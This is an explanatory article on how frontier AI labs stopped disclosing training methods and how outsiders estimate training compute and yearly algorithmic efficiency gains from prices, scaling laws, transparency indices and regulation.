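# Secret algorithmic improvements at frontier AI labs and how outsiders estimate them

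## What an undisclosed efficiency gain is

An undisclosed efficiency gain is a reduction in the computation needed to train a large language model to a given level of ability, which a company uses but has not disclosed. A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the numbers in the model's network to improve its predictions. The finished model's ability depends on how much computation the developer uses for training and how well the developer uses it. A better network design, a better training procedure or better text can each let a company reach the same ability with less computation.

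The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used to describe their methods in some detail but now disclose little. Suppose two of them release models with similar scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Both may have used the same amount of computation, or one may have used four times as much and the other made up the difference with a better method. Outsiders cannot tell which from the scores. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate statistically the effects of each model's computation, progress shared across the field, and whatever is specific to one developer. They needed to know how much computation each model had taken. For the large closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's products or a paid programming interface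 (API), the only figures the researchers could find were a website's estimates.

### Counting training compute

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and for most language models a simple product comes close to it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, explains the six. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, which adds four.

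The formula needs one adjustment for many current models, which use a mixture of experts. In these models, parts of the network consist of parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a gate sends each token to only a few of them. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends on the number of parameters active for each token, not the total. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open example that *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes, has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for any one token. Running the model still takes enough memory for all 47 billion, because the gate may send a token to any of the experts.

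A worked example requires a developer that still publishes both N and D. One is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and processed 33 trillion tokens in pre-training, the long first stage of training. So C ≈ 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This excludes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Using the total parameter count instead of the active count would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times too much.

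Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50% for large training runs. This method needs neither N nor D, which is why a leaked chip count can be so useful.

### Efficiency as a comparison

An efficiency gain is the ratio between two such counts. If an older method needs 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score and a newer method needs 10^24, the efficiency gain is four. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, multiplies this gain by the training compute to get "effective compute". A company that uses 10^24 FLOP with the newer method has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, the amount the older method would need for the same result.

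The size of an efficiency gain depends on which older method it is measured against, and it can also depend on the size of the training run. Ho cites an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM that preceded it. The Transformer's gain was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A lab with more chips can therefore get more out of the same published idea, and from outside this looks the same as having a better idea.

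Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher), fits the definition even less well. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the teacher's compute is left out. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* also list the training of a distillation parent among the compute that a developer need not include. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability but does not make a higher level possible with the same compute. An outsider who does not know that a model had a teacher will therefore think its developer's training method is better than it is.

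### What there is to hide

DeepSeek's V4 report gives a fair idea of what a closed lab keeps secret, because it discloses many details of the model's architecture, training and serving software. The architecture, or layout of the network, includes a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, that compresses what it stores of that text. In training, DeepSeek used an unusual rule for updating the parameters, and it built separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one. The serving software, which runs the finished model for users, keeps intermediate results on disk so that it doesn't have to repeat the work when two requests begin with the same text.

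Even DeepSeek is vague about its training data. Its model card for V4 describes the pre-training text only as public data from the internet and licensed data from third parties (DeepSeek, 2026). This is a large gap, since Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of what people usually call algorithmic progress.

Better architecture, training methods and data can all increase the capability a model gains from a given amount of training compute. Better serving software makes inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers, cheaper or faster without changing the model's capability. A company might halve its prices through better serving software alone, and an outsider would be wrong to take the cut as a sign of better training.

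The distinction is not exact, because some architectural changes mainly reduce the compute needed to generate answers. With a million tokens of context, V4's larger model uses only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, although it has more active parameters. The saving comes from compressed attention.

Software that speeds up training is another case that is hard to classify. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", and he included ways of running a model more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, objects that this invites double counting. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips work at 60% of their peak. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, utilisation drops to 40%, and engineers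 bring it back to 60%. Their work counts as a multiplier of 1.5. But with utilisation back at 60%, the company's training compute has grown in proportion to its number of chips, so multiplying that growth by 1.5 counts the engineers' work twice. The objection seems right if compute is measured in operations performed, but Amodei's broader usage is reasonable if it is measured in dollars. A good part of the disagreement over published rates of progress comes from not saying which measure is meant.

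Training efficiency and serving efficiency can conflict. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, describes how demand after ChatGPT pushed developers towards "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than the cheapest training run for the same ability would use. Halving the parameters and tripling the tokens raises training compute by half but roughly halves the cost of each answer, which is worthwhile for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A small model that is cheap to serve may therefore have been very expensive to train.

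### From a price to an efficiency

A closed lab publishes neither N nor D, so outsiders begin with what they can observe and work inwards:

price or speed → serving cost → active parameters → training compute → efficiency

Estimating a model's efficiency gain from its price requires an assumption at each step. Outsiders first guess the developer's markup to get the cost of serving the model. They then estimate the active parameters from that cost, using a model of how fast given chips can produce tokens from a network of a given size, which requires assumptions about the serving software. To estimate training compute, they multiply the active parameters by six and by the number of training tokens. The token count is very hard to infer from the product, and it is hard to check even when the parameters are public. Amodei noted that outsiders could verify the size of an earlier DeepSeek model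 but not the number of tokens used to train it. Finally, they compare the model's score with the scores of models whose compute is better known.

Erdil took some of these steps in December 2024, using the price and speed of OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate that it had around 200 billion total parameters. Erdil added that the figure "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

Overestimating both parameters and training tokens by a factor of two can hide a fourfold difference in efficiency. For example, an invented model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. An outsider who guesses 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens will estimate 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the true figure. If a rival's model has the same score and did take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the outsider will conclude that the two companies are equally efficient, when the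 first used a quarter of the compute. The errors would have cancelled if the outsider had guessed twice the parameters and half the tokens. But there is reason to expect both errors to go in the same direction, because someone with no information about the token count will often assume a customary ratio of tokens to parameters, so overestimating the parameters leads them to overestimate the tokens too.

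Other kinds of evidence skip some of the early steps in the chain of inference. Testing a model on obscure facts gives evidence about its parameter count without requiring a guess about markups. A court filing that mentions chips and dates gives direct evidence of training compute. Fewer steps can then go wrong, though the evidence itself may be less reliable. Epoch AI grades each estimate in its database by how much it relies on assumptions. Its 90% ranges are a factor of 3 either way for the best estimates, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for speculative ones, and it gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate.

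When no other evidence is available, outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores by asking how much compute other models needed to score as well. This is a reasonable way to guess the compute, but it assumes that the developer is about as efficient as the others, so the estimate cannot help show whether the developer is more efficient. Epoch AI labels these estimates and advises researchers to drop them from any analysis of how scores relate to compute.

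### The two quantities that outsiders want

The field's yearly rate of gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability shrinks each year. This is different from one lab's advantage over another at a given date, and a high value of one is little evidence of a high value of the other. If every lab improves tenfold in a year by the same means, the rate is very high, but no lab's advantage over another has changed.

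An undisclosed efficiency gain doesn't necessarily give a lab an advantage, because another lab may have found the same improvement and also kept it secret. Amodei expected other companies to adopt DeepSeek's published innovations soon, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". Outsiders couldn't tell how many of those innovations US labs had already discovered.

The field's rate of improvement determines how far ahead in time an efficiency advantage puts a lab. A lab that is three times as efficient as its rival is a year ahead if the field gains threefold a year, but less than six months ahead if the field gains tenfold. Ho lists a published estimate of threefold a year and gives tenfold as a best guess.

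Rival companies care about the answer because they can use it to decide whether to spend their money on chips or on researchers, and to judge how long a lead will last. Governments care because many of their instruments, from export controls on chips to proposals for monitoring large data centres, target compute, and an efficiency gain lets a developer do more with the compute it has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must cover more and more hardware, or start out broad, to catch training to a given level of ability. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the possibility that restricting compute may also slow efficiency gains, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce them.

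The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission asks developers for compute estimates accurate to within 30%. Pre-training DeepSeek's larger V4 model took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the systemic-risk threshold, before any post-training. A company with an undisclosed fourfold efficiency gain over DeepSeek could build an equally capable model with about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

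## How leading labs stopped publishing their methods

For several years, outsiders could work out the training compute of a leading language model from its developer's paper. Companies stopped publishing enough detail for this gradually and at different times. A developer can keep a model's parameters private and still describe its method in enough detail for others to copy. OpenAI began withholding parameters in 2019 but kept describing its methods for a few more years. Most of the secrecy about methods dates from 2023 or later.

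### When papers still gave the numbers

Google researchers described the Transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design. Companies published such work partly to recruit researchers. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, describes how companies lured academics from universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing.

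In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of the chatbot and its predecessors, the company feared misuse and released only a version 8% of that size. It released the full model that November. OpenAI never released the parameters of GPT-3, the 2020 successor, and offered access through an API instead. But it published the model's size, about 175 billion parameters, which *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of the series, puts at 100 times GPT-2's. OpenAI's paper also gave the number of training tokens, 300 billion. Outsiders could calculate GPT-3's training compute from these two counts, even though they couldn't run the model on their own machines.

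The most useful disclosure of the period came from DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, in early 2022. Its researchers studied how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters (N) and tokens (D). Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, more of one means less of the other. They found that the two should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, and did better on most benchmarks. Because DeepMind published the method, other labs could use it to train their own models more efficiently.

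Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told Time in January 2023 that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the result would be wrong, because less careful companies could use it to build more powerful models. DeepMind went ahead partly because, he said, "we weren't the only people to know". If he was right, at least one other lab already had the same efficiency gain and had not disclosed it.

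Google published PaLM about a week after Chinchilla and disclosed its parameter count, the number of training tokens, the number of chips and the share of peak speed the chips reached. Outsiders could therefore calculate PaLM's training compute either from the parameters and tokens or from the hardware figures, and compare the results. They could do neither calculation for the next famous model.

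| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

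### GPT-4 and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

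The report contains a good deal of other matter, including a graph that comes close to disclosing the training compute. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict GPT-4's performance before training finished. It trained much smaller models, the largest with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI published the formula without the fitted values of a, b and c, and it scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can therefore see that the method worked, but not how much compute GPT-4 took.

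Some readers still tried to estimate the model's size from the graph. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written within weeks of the release, criticizes the report for omitting almost everything needed to understand the architecture. It applies published scaling laws to the graph and gets about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times the text available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Because that seemed implausible, it also applies mixture-of-experts scaling and gets about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Changing the assumed architecture therefore changes the estimated parameter count by a factor of about 15.

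Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023) in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* that the company was withholding details mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy GPT-4 quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable of harm. OpenAI's staff were still willing to talk in general terms. Ryan Lowe, who worked on making the model follow human intentions, told Kahn that OpenAI had spent about six months on post-training and had used GPT-4 itself to generate some of the data.

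Google was moving the same way before GPT-4 came out. In the January interview, Hassabis complained about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read published research without adding to it. Albergotti found that by February 2024 Google had shared little about the inner workings of Gemini, its main family of models, and that the top firms were asking employees to keep their results secret or, in some cases, to stop publishing papers altogether. Anthropic said it would publish all of its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the one large exception, publishing its research and letting almost anyone download its Llama models. A count of papers would have missed much of the change. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers, but fewer that explained how their most advanced models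 worked.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI took the new step of hiding this working and showing users only a summary, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival could have used the full text for distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several labs still produced reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. It puts DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 at 4 × 10^25, though the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

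### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Researchers now need several approvals before they can publish, and certain papers wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarizes the report. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* explains that the embargo applies to work the company considers strategic. One current researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ...". DeepMind responded that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

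The evidence is reasonably good for a leak. The newspaper had seven current and former DeepMind scientists as sources, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), and DeepMind defended the policy instead of denying it. It is unknown how many papers the rules have delayed or stopped.

Ho gives two rates of efficiency improvement, threefold and tenfold a year. At those rates, efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.2 during a six-month embargo, so a method may already be well behind what DeepMind uses when the lab publishes it.

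### The Transparency Index

The broadest measurement of how much developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, compiled the information themselves for six that did not, and let companies respond before the scores were final.

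The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

For anyone estimating efficiency, the scores on basic information about models matter more than the average, because this information would remove much of the guesswork. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary, lists six companies that scored zero in this category: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The category's four indicators cover basic properties, including size and architecture; a detailed description of the architecture; the other models from which the developer derived this one, which would include a teacher used for distillation;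 and the time and compute the model needs to answer on specified hardware. A company that scored zero may still have disclosed some of this, because it must disclose all the basic properties to get the point for them.

The fall of 18 points is a poor measure of how much companies retreated. The 2025 edition replaced the indicators for the first time and set stricter requirements for several. It also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored low. Without them, the 2025 average is about 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall. The earlier rise also partly reflected a change in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, which disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

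Changes in the indicators can't explain all of the retreat. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that it issued no technical report for Llama 4, its main model. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second to last in 2025.

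### What developers still publish

The total score is a rough guide to secrecy about methods. DeepSeek scored only 32, although its V4 report gives parameters, tokens and details of the architecture. The index also covers data sources, working conditions, users, government contracts and much else, so a company can explain its training method well and still score low. It can also gain many points from usage policies and safety procedures without disclosing anything that helps to estimate its efficiency.

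Open-weight developers publish the most information that is useful for this topic. DeepSeek has published its model weights and methods that other labs can adopt, including its compressed attention and a reinforcement learning procedure that needs less compute. IBM is the only company in Wan and colleagues' transparency index that describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. But they found DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba "relatively opaque", with an average score of 30.

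Outsiders also cannot count on the largest open-weight developers to remain open. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, the press had reported that Meta was discussing whether to drop its largest Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and that it planned to release its next generation of models closed. Meta then said that it would offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba also showed signs of moving towards closed models. By contrast, Baidu, a Chinese company long committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and named DeepSeek as a reason.

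Closed labs mostly publish safety research and system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI attached a long system card to the GPT-4 report. These documents rarely help outsiders with calculations about training, and companies don't always produce them on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation it had promised the US government, according to *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Google published the documents later, and the delay led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments.

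Even some safety research goes unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former lab employees who describe unpublished findings and long embargoes, some for public relations reasons, though it calls this evidence limited and anecdotal.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

Competition explains what labs withhold better than safety does. Sutskever listed it first among the reasons in 2023, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for holding back capabilities research. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work showing weak performance by Google's models, as well as work on flaws in OpenAI's. Safety doesn't readily explain the decision to withhold evidence of Gemini's weak performance, since publishing it seems unlikely to help anyone cause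 harm.

It is unclear how well secrecy protects a lead. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, asked people at top labs how secrecy affected progress. They usually said it did not, because staff change companies so quickly that the labs might as well publish. The speed with which rivals matched o1 supports this view. So does AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. But Epoch AI notes that a rival who understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run. Labs may expect only a few months' lead from secrecy, but even that can be very valuable.

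The argument from misuse is strongest for the models themselves. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti quoted in 2024, warns that people who download a model can disable its safety features and adapt it for abuse. A paper about efficient training gives them no such shortcut, because they would still need the chips, data and engineers to train a model. Such a paper is more useful to another large company or a state, so the worry about misuse becomes a worry about national security. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said that openness speeds progress, then asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from repurposing the technology.

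Another safety argument is that labs should keep their methods secret to slow progress. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, an essay from the period after GPT-4's release, praises DeepMind for apparently publishing less, arguing that published capabilities research feeds an arms race that could kill everyone. But DeepMind published Chinchilla partly because others already knew the result, and a lab in that position can do little to slow the field by keeping quiet.

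Labs also have an interest in how governments see these risks. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed labs would benefit from more scrutiny of such models. The warnings may still be true, but the labs' interest is a reason to want independent evidence for them.

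Critics of secrecy worry most about the pace of science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions would deprive researchers across industries of its work, and doubted that it would release a project like AlphaFold so readily again. Josh Albrecht of the startup Imbue told Albergotti in 2024 that the most successful AI companies were building on things that Google or universities had developed. Lab employees reply that ideas spread anyway. They may well be right about the leading labs, which can hire one another's staff. A university cannot learn a training method that way, and without the compute for large experiments it has little chance of rediscovering it.

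Hassabis agrees with the critics on the facts, but he told Albergotti in January 2026 that reduced sharing, though "a shame", was understandable given the commercial pressure, and that slower progress might be a good thing. Others have tried to rebuild open research outside the labs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has lobbied for public computing resources for academics. The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, was urging researchers to stay out of big technology companies and publish openly.

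Secrecy also makes it harder to check what a company says about its own models, and the problem has grown as labs build systems that they do not release at all. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies considered their strongest models too dangerous to release. Outsiders can't run benchmarks on such a model, let alone estimate its size. A company can open its work to selected auditors without publishing it. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how much to disclose. Such sharing can help with safety, but it doesn't improve anyone else's estimates of efficiency.

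Restrictions may also drive away researchers who want to publish. DeepMind was struggling to keep its top researchers by August 2026, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), though several other problems at the lab could explain this. Large labs can offset some of the loss by paying more than universities and smaller companies can.

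### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record much of what they no longer publish. They must keep technical documentation covering each model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, main design choices, data, training time and computation used. Some open-source models are exempt from this requirement. Developers must give the documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will.

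Little of the information that developers must report under the EU's AI Act reaches the public. Officials must keep any trade secrets they receive confidential. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to some information, including its architecture and parameter count, but the developer can protect its trade secrets from them too. The public gets a summary of the training content. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, from which a reader could usually infer that a model's training compute had reached 10^25 FLOP. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on transparency than the rest, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

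California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose little about their methods. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. For each new model of that size, they must publish a report that includes its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, though they may remove trade secrets from these documents. The law does not require developers to publish a model's architecture, number of parameters or exact training compute. If outsiders know that the law covers a model, they can infer only that its training took more than 10^26 FLOP.

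## Statistical estimates of how fast training efficiency improves

Developers publish little about their methods, so most estimates of the field's yearly efficiency gain are statistical, based on finished models' training compute, release dates and some measure of their ability. One method tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a fixed score. The other fits an equation that relates score, compute and date. Both usually give a several-fold gain per year, but the results vary too much to put much trust in any single figure.

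### The least compute for a fixed score

Take an invented benchmark and a target score of 50. In January 2024 the first model to reach 50 takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A second reaches it in January 2025 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third in January 2026 with 5 × 10^23. The researcher ignores any model that needed more compute than an earlier one. The requirement has fallen 16-fold in two years, so the yearly gain g is

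g = (first compute ÷ last compute)^(1/years) = 16^(1/2) = 4

A fourfold yearly gain means the compute requirement halves every six months. With more models, researchers plot the logarithm of compute against the date and take the rate from the slope of the best-fitting line.

Errors in the compute figures directly affect the estimated yearly gain. If the first model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is a factor of 2.8 a year, not 4. These errors have a larger effect when the models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the estimated compute. Epoch AI points out that treating that pair as a trend gives a gain of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million.

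The estimate also depends on the target score. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and about 20 days for 88%. When the target is near the current record, the trend line has to be fitted to few models over a short period.

The highest well-known estimate for language models comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fits a separate line for each of a dozen target scores. The slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a weighted average, favoring the better-supported lines, of about 60×. After considering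 other studies, Scher's best guess was 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

One critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed both and found that the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell only to 44×. The two models were suspect because many people in the field believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A line that starts from such a model falls steeply as soon as a more efficient model reaches the same score. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute, although training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. The critic also complained that a reliable method would not give slopes ranging from 2× to 30,000×, which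 still seems right.

Scher's estimate is also narrower than the title might suggest, because it measures only "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Later developers know that the level is attainable, and they can distil the earlier model and train for benchmarks that did not exist when it was built. A government could use a 60-fold yearly gain of this kind to estimate how soon a capability might spread to smaller developers, but the gain would not mean that a leading lab could get 60 times as much out of its next large training run.

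### Fitting an equation

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the second method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured ability by loss on collections of text that researchers had used for years. They began with the form of scaling law that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The two fractions are the losses from having too few parameters (N) and too few training tokens (D). To represent better methods, the researchers let each parameter and each token count for more in later years:

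N_eff = N × e^(r(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(s(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of the model, Y0 is a reference year, and r and s are the rates of improvement. They replaced N and D with N_eff and D_eff, then searched for the constants that best reproduced the recorded losses. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(r+s) a year when actual compute stays the same.

A 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites the study for a range of 2–6× a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 8.4-month figure to set its baseline. The study's data, however, end in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

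Ho worked with another group on a newer version. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The first step was to estimate k from families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. The next was to hold k fixed and calculate b for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so training efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

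The weak point of this estimate is the slope k. When k is lower, added compute raises capability less, so the equation attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods. Using Meta's Llama 2 family to estimate k gave a gain of 4× a year, while using its Llama 3.1 family gave 20×. Allowing for statistical error, the full range was 1× to 50×. The researchers had enough data to estimate k for only three model families, all of them Llama, with four models each. They therefore applied a slope from twelve of Meta's open-weight models to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

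| Study | Method | Central estimate of yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Equation, models from 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Equation, slope from Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Least compute for a fixed score | 10× | 2× to 400× (across estimates) |
| MIRI | Least compute for a fixed score | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) | 2× to 30,000× (across target scores) |

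Ho reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found that the error bars on pre-training estimates ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess, which counts all training compute, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, and Ho admits that this guess might change from one day to the next. Part of the evidence for a gain of several times a year comes from simpler comparisons. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 was in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used that difference and the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores to calculate a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

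### How secrecy affects the estimates

Both methods depend on estimates of the compute behind closed models. When a researcher tracks the least compute needed for a fixed score, errors in those estimates do not cancel out. A model whose compute is underestimated can become the minimum, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the calculation. An early version of Scher's analysis gave around 200× a year, before Scher found that the database had the wrong compute figures for a couple of open-weight models. Scher could correct those figures, but nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-5.

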